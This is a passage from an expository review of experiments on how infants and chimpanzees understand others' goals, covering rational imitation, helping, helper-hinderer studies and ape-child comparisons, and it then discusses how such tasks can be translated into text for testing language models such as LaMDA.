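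The researchers proposed that infants judge an action against its circumstances. A person whose hands are full has to press the lamp with her head, so an infant with free hands uses them instead. If the person's hands are free and she still uses her head, she must have some reason, so the infant copies her. On this view, infants separate the goal from the means and know when the means matters.

Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation in Infancy: Rational or Motor Resonance?*, noticed that the adult's posture differed between the conditions. A 14-month-old who leans over a lamp needs to put both hands on the table for support. The adult with free hands had hers on the table too, so infants saw a movement they could make themselves. The adult in the blanket leaned forward without support, which infants that age couldn't do. Paulus and colleagues tested 95 infants in five conditions,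 varying whether the adult's movement matched what infants could do and whether it looked efficient. Imitation depended more on whether the movement matched infants' abilities than on whether it looked efficient.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking "Rational Imitation" in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected another problem with the blanket. It made the adult look strange, so infants may have been watching the blanket instead of the head. Once infants had time to get used to the adult's appearance, the difference between the two conditions disappeared.

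Neither explanation accounts for everything infants do in similar tasks. 12-month-olds copied an adult's unusual action less often when a barrier had forced the adult to use it than when the adult had chosen it freely, and that task involved no leaning. In *Copying Actions and Copying Outcomes* (Nielsen, 2006), 204 children aged 12, 18 and 24 months watched an adult open a series of boxes. The 12-month-olds copied the adult's particular actions only if the demonstration gave them a logical reason to, and otherwise just opened the box. This fits the idea that young infants consider why someone chose a means. But 18-month-olds concentrated on the outcome when the adult was aloof, and were as likely to copy the actions as the outcome when the adult was sociable. By that age, what children copy depends partly on how the adult treats them, which a theory based on efficiency doesn't predict.

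The lamp result could be due to reasoning, posture or distraction, and the original two conditions don't distinguish between these explanations. Someone who tests a language model on the lamp scene and scores "use your hand" as correct when the adult is wrapped in the blanket is assuming that the 2002 explanation is right.

### Helping

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) gave 24 toddlers aged 18 months ten chances to help an adult. In one task, the adult dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and tried and failed to reach it. In another, the adult bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet with hands full of magazines. Nobody offered the toddlers a reward or praise.

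Each task had a control in which much the same thing happened but the adult had no problem. For example, the adult deliberately threw the peg on the floor. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, and in six of the ten tasks they helped significantly more often than in the control. They helped after about five seconds on average, usually before the adult had looked at them or said anything.

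A toddler who simply likes handing things back would have returned the thrown peg too. But the adult in the control didn't reach for the peg, and 18-month-olds may have learned to hand things over when someone stretches out an arm. That habit is a weaker explanation for the cabinet task, because the child had to open a door that the adult wasn't reaching for. Warneken and Tomasello used tasks with different problems and solutions, which makes any single habit a poor explanation of all the results, but four of the ten tasks showed no reliable difference from the control.

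Failing to help is much weaker evidence about whether a child understands a goal. Fourteen-month-olds can tell which of two objects someone is reaching for, yet toddlers don't help appropriately until well into their second year. A child who understands the goal may not know what would help, or may want to keep the object.

### The helper and the hinderer

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) built on infants' apparent understanding of goals to test whether they like those who help. Infants were habituated to a puppet show in which one character helped a climber up a hill and another hindered it. Afterward, 14 of the 16 infants aged 10 months and all 12 aged 6 months reached for the helper.

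To test whether infants just liked upward movement, the researchers showed other infants the same puppets pushing an eyeless circle that never moved by itself. These infants chose the puppet that pushed it up as often as the one that pushed it down. The control was sensible, but it removed the climber's bouncing as well as its goal.

*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (Scarf, Imuta and colleagues, 2012) proposed that infants chose as they did because they like bouncing and dislike collisions. In the original show, both puppets collided with the climber, but the climber bounced only after being helped. Scarf and colleagues first removed the bounce and paired the helper with a neutral puppet that touched nobody. Seven of eight infants chose the neutral puppet. They then tested 16 infants in each of three conditions. When the climber bounced in only one puppet's scene, whether or not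 that puppet was the helper, 12 of 16 infants chose that puppet in each case. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants split eight to eight.

Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the two groups had shown infants different displays. In the 2007 display, the climber's pupils were fixed so that it looked uphill, and it slowed down as it climbed and sped up as it fell, as though struggling against gravity. Scarf's climber had loose pupils that dropped, so it looked downhill much of the time. It also moved at a uniformly fast speed, kept rising between the helper's bumps, and started down before the hinderer touched it. If the climber had no clear goal, neither puppet would look helpful, and a bounce might then determine which one infants chose.

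Hamlin first showed infants of 6 to 11 months both groups' published videos. Twenty of 24 chose the helper after the 2007 videos, compared with 9 of 24 after Scarf's, although the climber bounced at the top in both. The two sets differed in several ways, so Hamlin also filmed new videos for which the two explanations made opposite predictions. Nineteen of 25 infants chose the helper when the climber looked uphill but didn't bounce, and 12 of 25 did when it bounced but didn't look uphill.

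The logic of the new videos is excellent, but the numbers are small. The two new conditions differ by seven infants, and the difference only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.04). Hamlin also left out 53 of the 151 infants in the two experiments, mostly because they were fussy, chose neither puppet or saw a procedural mistake. Scarf's results are no more secure. If 16 infants chose at random, at least 12 would choose a given puppet about 4% of the time. *An Eye on Animacy and Intention* (Martin, Perry and Kaufman, 2016) continued the discussion of what the climber's eyes contributed.

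Studies with larger samples have not replicated the original finding. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tried to replicate it using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen of 32 infants chose the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) reports a replication by 37 laboratories on five continents, which followed a standardized procedure and registered their plan and analysis in advance. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. Infants chose the helper 49.34% of the time. In the control condition, where the puppets pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% of infants chose the puppet that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other. *Correction to "Infants' Social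 Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025) clarified the description of one statistical analysis and changed no conclusions.

The replication doesn't show that infants can't infer the climber's goal. To prefer the helper, an infant has to work out what the climber wants, see that one puppet advances that goal, and like puppets that do so. If any of these steps is missing, infants will choose the helper about half the time. The replication is strong evidence against the preference in this procedure at these ages, but it provides little evidence about goal understanding. For the same reason, the original result was not very direct evidence of goal understanding.

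### Which comparisons to keep

The number of toddlers who pick up a peg, or of infants who touch a lamp with their heads, means little without the comparison condition. A researcher who gives one of these tasks to a language model therefore needs to include both conditions and report the difference between them.

Keeping both conditions doesn't settle the disagreement about what the difference between them means. If psychologists can't say whether infants copied the head action because of the adult's reasons or her posture, reproducing the infants' pattern doesn't show that a model understands reasons. The dumbbell and refused-toy tasks are better starting points, because in both the goal differs from the outcome and the comparison is fairly easy to interpret.

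| Task | Claim it supports | Control that carries the inference | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for one of two toys | Infants from about 6 months link a reach to its object | A rod touches the toy, or the back of a hand drops onto it | Widely replicated; disagreement over how infants learn it |
| Detour after the obstacle has gone | By 12 months, infants expect efficient action towards an end point | The same jump when the obstacle blocked nothing | Well supported for surprise; weaker for prediction |
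| Failed attempts | Toddlers of 18 months infer an outcome they never saw | A device makes the same movements; no demonstration | Strong for the dumbbell; disputed where the parts suggest the answer |
| Accidental and purposeful acts | Infants of 14 to 18 months copy what the adult meant to do | The adult marks one action as an accident and varies the order | Supported, but tone of voice remains a rival |
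| Unwilling and unable adult | From 9 months, infants distinguish reasons for the same failure | The infant gets no toy in either condition | Supported, but the adult's manner also differs |
| Lamp switched on with the head | Infants of 14 months consider why someone chose a means | The adult's hands are free or occupied | Disputed: posture and distraction may explain it |
| Helping | Toddlers of 18 months act on another person's unmet goal | Similar events in which the adult has no problem | Supported in six of ten tasks |
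| Helper and hinderer | Infants prefer those who advance another's goal | The puppets push a lifeless object | No preference found across 37 laboratories |

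## What happened when children's tasks were given to apes

Chimpanzees, like infants, cannot say what they think a person is trying to do, so psychologists have given them most of the classic infant tasks, usually with food in place of toys. The apes have often passed, but researchers disagree about what a pass means and whether apes' scores are comparable to children's.

### Sarah and the filmed problems

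The best-known experiment of this kind predates most of the infant tasks. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether a chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", their term for attributing mental states to oneself and others. They tested one chimpanzee, Sarah, who was 14 and had lived in a laboratory since before her first birthday. She had learned a simplified visual language and had taken cognitive tests five days a week for ten years.

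Sarah, a chimpanzee, watched four 30-second films of a man in a cage trying to reach some bananas. In one film the bananas hung from the ceiling, and in the other three they lay outside the bars. In two of those three, a box was in the way, and in one of these the box was weighed down with cement blocks. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each film, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room, so she couldn't read the answer in his face as the horse Clever Hans did with his questioners. One photograph showed the man doing something that would solve his problem, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell, and the trainer came back and told her whether she was right. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the film with the cement blocks.

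Sarah can't have matched objects in the photographs to objects in the films, because every film contained the same objects. Premack and Woodruff then showed her films of someone locked in a cage, someone shivering beside a heater that had gone out, someone with an unplugged record player, and someone whose hose had come off the tap. She chose among photographs of a key, a burning paper wick, a plugged-in cord and an attached hose, and made no errors. Her choices of the cord and the hose prove little, since she could have picked whichever photograph looked most like something in the film. The researchers therefore gave her photographs that were harder to tell apart. She had to distinguish an intact key from a twisted or broken one, for example, or a burning wick from an unlit or burnt-out one, and she made one error in 12 choices.

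In a commentary the same year, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues objected that Sarah might just have matched objects that go together, such as a key and a lock, regardless of who was behind the door or what they wanted. The finer choices partly answer this objection, because knowing that keys go with locks doesn't help anyone choose between an intact key and a broken one. But Sarah had often watched her trainers light the heater, and she may have chosen the burning wick because she had seen them use one. Premack and Woodruff considered a similar explanation, that an animal recognizes an unfinished sequence and picks the piece that completes it, and accepted that their first experiment couldn't rule it out. The films also had the same weakness as the china cup scene. People in locked cages usually want to get out, so Sarah could have chosen the key without using anything the actor did.

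Another of their experiments is harder to explain by association. The researchers filmed the banana problems with two actors, Sarah's favourite trainer, Keith, and a man they called Bill, whom she showed no affection for. Sarah chose between a photograph of a solution and one that usually showed a mishap, such as the man falling over the box. She chose the solution on all eight trials with Keith but on only two of eight with Bill. The trainer approved every choice, so he wasn't teaching her this pattern. An animal that only completes familiar sequences should complete them the same way for both men.

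Sarah might have chosen certain photographs simply because she liked them. When the researchers added a mishap that had nothing to do with the film, three of the seven mishaps she chose for Bill were irrelevant. But when they offered her only mishaps she had previously found about equally attractive, she picked a mishap for Bill on ten of 12 trials, and nine of the ten fitted the film.

Sarah was evidently relating the photographs to the films, but what question she was answering is less clear. She might have been choosing what the man would do, what he should do, or what she wanted to happen to him, and Premack and Woodruff had no way to tell her which they meant. If she was choosing what she wanted, she still had to recognize what would count as success for Keith, but her score doesn't measure how well she predicts what people will do.

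Twenty years later, *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) reviewed the research that followed and found no substantial progress. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who ran many of the later experiments, had concluded in 1997 that chimpanzees do not understand the psychological states of others, but they changed their minds over the next decade. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (2008), they wrote that the best evidence comes from experiments involving accidents and unsuccessful attempts, as in the infant research.

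### Accidents, refusals and failed attempts

Call and Tomasello (1998), in *Distinguishing intentional from accidental actions*, tested chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and three. The subjects first learned that a marker showed which box held a reward. In the test, the experimenter deliberately placed the marker on the box with the reward and accidentally dropped it on an empty one. Because the marker had been on both boxes, a subject who had learned only that it means food had no reason to prefer either. All three species preferred the box marked on purpose, and the three-year-olds did so most reliably.

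The preference was strongest in the early trials, so the subjects probably didn't learn it during the test, but they could have learned it in training. If the experimenter always set the marker down carefully during training, a subject might choose whichever box received the more familiar movement. *Young and juvenile chimpanzees' reactions to intentional versus accidental and inadvertent actions* (Povinelli, Perilloux and colleagues, 1998), from the same year, also gives reason for caution. In that experiment, chimpanzees learned to point to a human trainer to get food, and trainers then did something unwelcome either deliberately or by accident. The chimpanzees gave no sign of telling the two apart.

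Call, Hare and colleagues got a clearer result in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004), which used the same contrast that Behne and colleagues used with infants. A human failed to give a chimpanzee food, either because he was unwilling or because he was unable. Without any training, the chimpanzees begged more and left the testing station earlier when he was unwilling. The infants had shown impatience in other ways, but this doesn't matter because they too responded differently to the two kinds of failure.

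Call and Tomasello's review describes a chimpanzee experiment that largely avoids the main weakness of the infant study, the difference in the adult's manner. A person handled a box containing food and behaved identically in both conditions at the moment when the chimpanzee had to react. Only the earlier events differed, making the person seem to be trying to open the box in one condition and playing with it in the other. Chimpanzees left earlier when the person seemed to be playing. The review cites the experiment as unpublished work, so its details are hard to check.

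Failed attempts provide weaker evidence about apes than about toddlers. In *Imitation of intentional manipulatory actions in chimpanzees*, Myowa-Yamakoshi and Matsuzawa (2000) first let five adult chimpanzees play freely with some containers to see what they would do without a demonstration. A human then tried and failed to open each container, and later opened it, either by hand or with an irrelevant tool. The chimpanzees didn't reproduce the exact movements, but they copied the choice between hand and tool after both failures and successes.

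Unlike Meltzoff's toddlers, the chimpanzees copied a strategy they had seen, which was visible even when the human's attempt failed. They could copy it without working out what the human wanted. Opening a container is also an obvious thing to do with one. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees anticipate intentions by using the direction and causal effects of objects as cues.

Tomasello and Carpenter (2005), in *The emergence of social cognition in three young chimpanzees*, transferred infant tasks more directly, giving three chimpanzees aged one to five ten studies designed for human infants. The chimpanzees, raised mostly by people, usually knew the person testing them. According to Call and Tomasello's review, they completed actions they had seen a human try and fail to do, and copied intentional actions more often than accidental ones. They resembled infants in many ways, but never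 tried to share attention with anyone. These results suggest that a chimpanzee can pass such tasks, but a sample of three gives little evidence of how many would.

### Rational imitation and helping

*Enculturated chimpanzees imitate rationally* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues, 2007) reports a version of the lamp experiment with six human-raised chimpanzees. A person operated six devices in odd ways, pressing them with his forehead or foot or sitting on them. Sometimes his hands were free, and sometimes he had no choice, for instance because he was carrying a heavy bucket. The chimpanzees copied the odd action more often when his hands had been free.

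Call and Tomasello argued that if the experiment shows the same thing in chimpanzees as in infants, then chimpanzees understand why a person chooses a particular means as well as what the person is trying to do. But within four years of their review, other researchers were attributing the infant result to posture or to the distracting blanket. Unresolved disputes about a task carry over when it is given to a new species. The posture explanation is harder to apply here, because the chimpanzees saw several different body parts in use, but the distraction explanation might still apply, since a man holding a heavy bucket gives an animal something else to look at.

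Warneken and Tomasello also gave their 2006 helping tasks to three young human-raised chimpanzees. The chimpanzees reliably handed over objects an adult was reaching for but didn't reliably help with other problems, such as the closed cabinet. So, unlike the toddlers, they may just have learned to give things to people who stretch out an arm.

Researchers have also questioned later helping experiments. In *Reply to 'Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct'*, Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018) defend an explanation called stimulus enhancement, in which something draws an animal's attention to an object, making the animal more likely to handle it. If handling the object happens to benefit someone else, the animal appears to help. A control in which the object attracts just as much attention, but nobody needs it, would distinguish stimulus enhancement from actual helping.

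Call and Tomasello base their case on the combined results of ten studies. They accept that a learned rule about behaviour could explain almost any single result, and Povinelli has argued that such rules may be all that apes have. But the begging, the helping and the choice of boxes would each need a different rule, and there is no independent evidence that the animals had learned any of these rules. The argument is reasonable, although several of the studies used the same few human-raised animals, so the ten results are not fully independent.

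### Can anyone compare an ape's score with a child's?

Many researchers compared apes and children directly, usually concluding that children were better. Boesch (2007), in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, objected that the two groups had not taken the same test. The children lived with their families, while the apes lived in captivity. A member of their own species tested the children, usually in the same room and often with a parent present. The apes faced a human through bars or mesh, without their mothers, and had to solve human problems with human materials.

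Boesch found 23 recent papers that compared humans with chimpanzees or other apes on cognitive tasks. Of the 16 that put only the apes behind a barrier, 13 concluded that humans were superior, compared with one of the seven that didn't. All ten papers that used such a barrier and let a parent stay with the child concluded that humans were superior, as did none of the five that had neither the barrier nor the parent.

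These differences are large, but they don't show that barriers lower apes' scores. The papers covered topics as different as visual search and helping, and researchers may have used barriers more often for tasks that apes find harder. Testing the same apes on the same task with and without a barrier would show whether the barrier lowers their scores, but Boesch knew of nobody who had used control trials to measure the effect of these mismatches.

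Another problem is that a child on a parent's lap may pick up cues from the parent, who knows the right answer. Boesch thinks a video from the 2006 helping study shows this happening. A control condition removes the problem only if the parent behaves the same way in both conditions, and a parent who wants the child to help might behave differently.

Boesch also argued that Western middle-class children don't represent all humans. In the studies he collected, most of these children passed a false-belief test by age four. Most children in some other societies passed at seven or nine, and one group still failed at 14. He added that experiments with human actors show only what chimpanzees understand about humans and may underestimate what they understand about each other.

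Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, replied that experimenters control for most of the differences in procedure. They knew of no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and noted that human-raised apes seem to have more. They also saw no evidence that Western middle-class children differ from other children in basic abilities at very early ages. This matters for tests of goal understanding because the cultural differences Boesch reported in understanding others came from false-belief tests of older children.

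In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) renewed the criticism by examining nine influential papers that reported a human advantage. In all nine, the apes and children differed in testing environment, task preparation, recruitment and test procedure, and only one paper tested apes and children of overlapping ages. One paper compared 12-month-old children with apes whose average age was 19 years.

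In one study of pointing, about half of the 12-month-olds pointed at a toy they couldn't reach without first moving closer, while none of the ten apes pointed at food from a distance. The researchers inferred that only humans assume the shared understanding that pointing from a distance depends on. But the food was six metres from the apes, while the toys were less than two metres from the children. When Leavens and others offered food to 166 chimpanzees at about the distance used for children, roughly half signalled without moving closer. Much of the supposed difference between the species may have come from how far away the experimenters put the food.

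Preparation can matter as much as distance. In *Comprehension of novel communicative signs by apes and human children*, Tomasello, Call and Gluckman had an adult help 48 children and nine apes find a reward, for instance by pointing at the right container. The children did better on average, but Leavens and colleagues report that the two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children when the adult pointed. Two animals picked out after the results were known are weak evidence, but averaging them with apes who had rarely seen anyone point would hide any effect of upbringing. Upbringing can't fully explain apes' successes, though. Call gave up a strong version of that explanation after experiments showed that apes without a human upbringing also understand some things about other minds.

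Leavens and colleagues also claim more broadly that nobody can test whether a mental state causes a behaviour, because nobody can observe the mental state separately from the behaviour. This would rule out conclusions about children as well as apes. But construct validity doesn't require separate observation, since Cronbach and Meehl designed their method for attributes that nobody can observe directly.

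The criticisms of procedure weaken claims that one species outperforms another more than they weaken findings that a single species behaves differently in two conditions. The chimpanzees sat behind the same barrier whether the human was unwilling or unable to feed them, so the barrier can't explain why they left earlier in one condition. A procedure that doesn't suit the animal could still hide an ability, because an animal that ignores the experimenter will behave the same way in both conditions.

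### What a fair transfer requires

A task is fair to a new kind of subject if the subject can perceive the events, has a reason to respond, can show the tested ability in its response, and faces the same contrast between conditions as the original subjects.

Sarah could follow the films partly because she had watched a lot of television. Without that experience, a wrong choice might have shown only that she couldn't make sense of moving pictures. An animal that sees the whole scene may still attend to the wrong part of it, as the dogs did when they followed the moving container. Byrnit (2006) thinks the cups and screens in many food-finding tasks distract apes from the experimenter's cues. She describes chimpanzees who had done badly on the standard task but used a person's gaze when the food was in a tube.

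A subject may also understand a situation but have no interest in acting on it. In Warneken, Chen and Tomasello's *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (2006), an adult stopped in the middle of a shared activity. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to continue, and none of the three chimpanzees did. But the chimpanzees had no interest in some of the games, so their failure to respond is poor evidence that they didn't know what the adult had been trying to do. Yamamoto (2021), in *"Unwilling" versus "Unable"*, describes several social behaviours for which chimpanzees seem to have the necessary understanding but not the motivation. Competition for food often gives them a better reason to respond, and Call and Tomasello attribute many of the positive results since the late 1990s to it.

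A test may fail to detect what an ape understands because of the response it requires. Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, recognize successful actions, but fail to imitate them*, found that chimpanzees recognized which of a person's bodily actions had previously solved a problem, but didn't copy those actions on their own turn. A test that measured only imitation would have missed this recognition. Experimenters can change the response to suit the subject, as they did when they measured begging in chimpanzees and reaching in infants, but a change can also make the task easier for one group. Leavens and colleagues describe a study in which the researchers couldn't teach young children to point at an experimenter, so they let the children put a hand on a handprint, while the apes still had to point through a hole in a plastic barrier. The children then did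 better, and the researchers attributed the difference to the children's understanding.

When a children's task is adapted for apes, keeping the contrast between an unwilling person and an unable one matters more than keeping the materials. Food can replace a toy, and leaving the room can replace looking away as the measured response, as long as that contrast remains.

### Applying the conditions to language models

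Like an ape, a language model can fail to take in a scene, but the tester can check this more easily with a model. Before asking what the person in the kitchen wanted, the tester can ask which way the person reached and where the cup landed. If the model gets these facts wrong, its answer about the goal is weak evidence of whether it understands goals.

Language models have no close counterpart to an ape's motivation. A model doesn't get hungry, lose interest in a game or distrust a stranger, and it responds because its developers trained it to. It may still answer a different question from the one the tester had in mind, as Sarah perhaps did. For example, it may say what should happen to a cup when the tester meant to ask where the person was trying to put it. The tester can state the intended question, but some models may decline to answer or ignore the required format. Those responses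 should be recorded separately from answers that name the wrong goal.

Tests of language models also need a suitable response, because a model might identify a goal correctly but fail to write it in the required form, or name it correctly but fail to act on it. The contrast between conditions transfers best to language models, because a tester can show each version of the kitchen scene to the same model in a new conversation.

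Language models also face no cages or barriers, and no parent sits beside them with a revealing expression, although the wording of the scene can still give away the answer. Boesch's point about human actors does apply to models. A model that infers human goals from stories about humans has not shown that it can infer the goals of animals or other programs.

The closest counterpart to upbringing is training. Critics of ape research complained that the apes had too little preparation compared with the children, whereas a language model has usually had more than a child, and may have had far more. No tester can give a toddler that preparation or remove it from a finished model, so saying that a model "performs like an 18-month-old" has the same problem as saying that a chimpanzee performs worse than one. The tester can instead compare the model's answers when the person reaches up with its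 answers when the person reaches across, because the model's training is the same in both cases.

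## Turning a children's task into text or pictures for a model

An infant in a goal experiment watches an event, while a language model reads a description of it or, if the model accepts images, gets a picture and a question about it. Whoever prepares this material chooses which parts of the scene to include, and may give the model information that the infant had to work out or omit information that the infant used.

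### Describing the scene

In one version of the kitchen scene, the person reaches up with the used paper cup and the cup falls into the bin. A tester could write this version in at least four ways.

| Description | What the wording gives away |
|---|---|
| Ana tries to put the cup on the shelf, but it falls into the bin. | The goal |
| Ana reaches for the shelf, but the cup falls into the bin. | The target of the reach, and that something went wrong |
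| Ana lifts the cup level with the shelf. It slips and lands in the bin. | That the fall was an accident |
| Ana lifts the cup level with the shelf. Her fingers open. The cup lands in the bin. | Very little |

With the first description, the model only has to repeat what it has read. The second is nearly as bad, because "reaches for the shelf" names the target and even "but" signals that the outcome wasn't the intended one. The fourth gives away the least, but it may leave out too much. A reader can't see Ana snatch at the falling cup, as someone in the room could, and so can't tell whether she let go on purpose. That makes "the bin" a reasonable answer. The tester can restore the evidence by describing more of her movements, such as a second lift after the cup has fallen.

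A written scene also leaves out irrelevant objects. A real kitchen contains a kettle, a window and a row of drawers, and an infant has to pick out what matters. The written scene mentions only a cup, a shelf and a bin. Writers usually mention things because they matter, so a model trained on their writing can guess that the goal involves the shelf or the bin without using anything Ana did. Adding the kettle and the drawers to every version of the scene makes this guess harder.

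Adapting a task for a model also changes its timing. A written version can replace a series of habituation trials with "she does this six times". The model also receives the beginning and the end together, whereas an infant has to wait for the end. For this reason, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) had to reword their instructions in *LEVANTE-bench*, which gave models a set of tasks designed for children aged 5 to 12.

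Researchers still convert many human studies into stories. *CogToM* (2026) includes seven text tasks on intention. In one, the model must judge whether a character's intention was as harmful as the outcome. This separates the goal from the outcome, provided the story doesn't state what the character meant to do.

### Replacing a look with a question

Looking-time experiments measure an infant's gaze without asking the infant anything. A model has no gaze to measure, so the tester usually asks it a question. The tester can ask for a prediction ("What will Ana do next?") or a judgment of surprise ("Which of these endings is more surprising?"). These are different tests, since infants and adults who understand detours still predicted the usual path in the experiment by Paulus and colleagues. A third question, "What was Ana trying to do?", presupposes that Ana was trying to do something, which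 an infant watching a hand or a rod touch a toy has to work out.

Answer options can also give away the answer. Meltzoff's toddlers had to come up with the idea of pulling the dumbbell apart, but a model that chooses among "pull it apart", "squeeze it" and "put it down" only has to recognize it. An open question avoids this problem, but then somebody has to judge the answers.

With some models, the tester can skip the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to two endings. This is closer to looking time, because it measures what the model expects without asking for a report. But a phrase can be probable just because it is familiar, so the tester has to check whether the probabilities change when Ana's action changes.

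Testers also have to decide how many times to run each prompt. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Ten runs of one prompt are not equivalent to testing ten participants, and if the wording gives away the goal, it does so in every run. More runs make the estimate for that prompt more precise, but testers need to use more scenes and wordings to find out whether the model would do as well with a different cup, shelf or description of the reach.

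### Twelve children's tasks for LaMDA

In an early attempt at this kind of translation, *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) turned twelve developmental experiments into conversations with LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters. They preferred LaMDA partly because Google had not trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. They thought this method might remove the mistakes that the tests were looking for.

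The researchers copied any words the original experimenters had spoken to children, with small changes. They replaced measures of looking time with questions about preference and described puppet shows in prose. They also renamed people and objects to make the published versions harder to recognize. They ran each task ten times. Four people, two of them blind coders, scored the responses from 0 to 5 and agreed closely. Four of the twelve tasks concerned goals.

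| Task | What LaMDA had to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | Recognize that an actor was reaching a goal irrationally | 4.2 |
| Reaching for one of two objects | Say which object the actor would reach for after they swapped places | 1.98 |
| Helper and hinderer | Say which character it would rather engage with | 5.0 |
| Helping, object out of reach | Offer help when the actor needed it | 4.28 |
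| Helping, physical obstacle | Offer help when the actor needed it | 3.62 |

LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral tasks and 1.34 on tasks about cause and effect. Kosoy and colleagues suggested that people may pass on social understanding through language, while understanding objects, actions and causes may require exploring the physical world.

The translation into text could also explain the scores. A puppet show about helping is easy to put into words, and words such as "helps" already imply approval. The reaching task requires the model to keep track of two objects that have changed places, and neither answer is clearly right, because the actor's goal might have been the object or the place. The high score on the detour task is also a problem for the researchers' explanation. They had classed the task under perception, where LaMDA did badly overall, and then attributed the high score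 to the task's use of social understanding. If researchers can reclassify a task after seeing the result, their explanation can fit almost any pattern of scores.

### What a score from 0 to 5 measures

The 0-to-5 scale combines correctness with relevance, clarity and similarity to human answers. A response gets 0 if the model fails a control question, invents things or says something irrelevant. It gets 1 if it is "human-like" but less than 25% correct. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 correspond to higher percentages, and a 4 also means the response is "slightly unclear". A 5 means the response is completely correct and as proficient as a child's.

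A single average can therefore describe very different behaviour. Suppose a task has one question and the model is run ten times. Four correct answers and six irrelevant ones average 2.0, and so do three correct answers, five wrong ones and two irrelevant ones. In the first case, every relevant answer was right, and the model failed only by giving irrelevant answers. In the second, most relevant answers named the wrong object. LaMDA's 1.98 on the reaching task could reflect either pattern.

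A more accurate model can also answer less like a child. Three-year-olds usually get false-belief questions wrong, so a model that answered like a three-year-old would usually get them wrong too.

Kosoy and colleagues describe LaMDA's averages of 2.91 for perception and 2.86 for theory of mind as "at chance", but they don't calculate what a guesser would score. On a single question, a model that guessed would get 5 if right and 1 if wrong, so it would average 3 with two options and 2 with four. The chance score therefore varies from task to task. They also use the term loosely, describing a score of 3.74 on one false-belief task as chance performance and 3.66 on another as the model's best result in that area.

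Tan and colleagues measured accuracy and likeness separately. They compared how often models and children were right, whether they found the same questions difficult, and whether they chose the same wrong answers. For the last comparison they used a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another:

D = Σ d(a) × ln(d(a) / m(a))

Here d(a) is the share of children who chose answer a, m(a) is the share of the model's runs that produced it, and Σ means adding up the results for all the answers. D is 0 when the proportions are identical. Suppose "the shelf" is correct, and 70% of children choose it while 30% choose "the bin". A model that says "the shelf" in 50% of its runs gets D = 0.08, which makes it more like the children than a more accurate model that says it in 90% of its runs and gets D = 0.15.

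The measure needs many runs. If the second model had said "the shelf" in all ten runs, its share for "the bin" would be 0 and D would be infinite. Tan and colleagues prevent this by adding a trillionth to every share, which brings D down to about 7.7. Changing one answer out of ten would still turn a close match into a terrible one. They ran each question at least ten times, which is enough for a rough estimate of accuracy but can leave this comparison very unstable.

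### Why the perfect score says little

LaMDA's only perfect score, 5.0, was for preferring the helper to the hinderer. A reader who dislikes obstructive people can choose the helper without working out what either character was trying to do, because the description includes the goal and who helped. The score would be evidence of goal understanding only if LaMDA had identified the helper from the characters' movements alone.

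The score also implies a match with children that probably doesn't exist. In the replication by 37 laboratories, infants chose the helper about half the time, so a model that always chooses the helper doesn't behave like those infants. The paper by Kosoy and colleagues appeared before that replication, but there was already evidence that infants don't always side with the helper. The 2013 study it cites for this task reported in its title that infants prefer those who harm "dissimilar others".

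The helping scores have a different problem. LaMDA sometimes offered help whether or not the drop was an accident, whereas the toddlers in Warneken and Tomasello's study helped less after a deliberate drop. If half the prompts described accidents and half described deliberate drops, a chatbot that always offered help would score 3, because it would be wrong about the deliberate drops. LaMDA scored higher, at 4.28 and 3.62, so it may sometimes have distinguished the two. But the tables break down the scores by the kind of problem the actor had, so they don't show how much more often LaMDA offered help after an accident.

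### Measuring a bias instead of a right answer

Ruis, Findeis and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs Selectively Encode the Goal of an Agent's Reach?*, adapted Woodward's reaching task differently. They gave language models deliberately ambiguous examples in which the goal of a reach could be either the object or its location. They then measured which interpretation each model favoured when an agent acted purposefully, when an agent acted accidentally, and when an inanimate object was acted upon.

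This avoids having to decide that "the bear" is the correct answer. If a model favours one interpretation to the same degree in all three situations, the bias has nothing to do with goals. The model might simply tend to repeat a noun. A bias that appears only when the agent acts on purpose is more interesting. Two of the models had one, but it differed from the bias that humans show and was not stable when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning.

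The second finding is more serious than the first. A model could reasonably differ from infants about whether people reach for objects or places, since 3-month-olds and 6-month-olds seem to differ about this too. But the actor's goal doesn't depend on how the scene is worded. If a paraphrase changes the model's answer, the result partly reflects the wording, and a tester who used only one version could have reported either conclusion, depending on which version they used.

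### Moving shapes in place of words

Animations avoid most of these problems with wording. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of short silent videos for testing both infants and machines. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Each test shows eight videos in which a shape behaves consistently, then an expected or unexpected ending.

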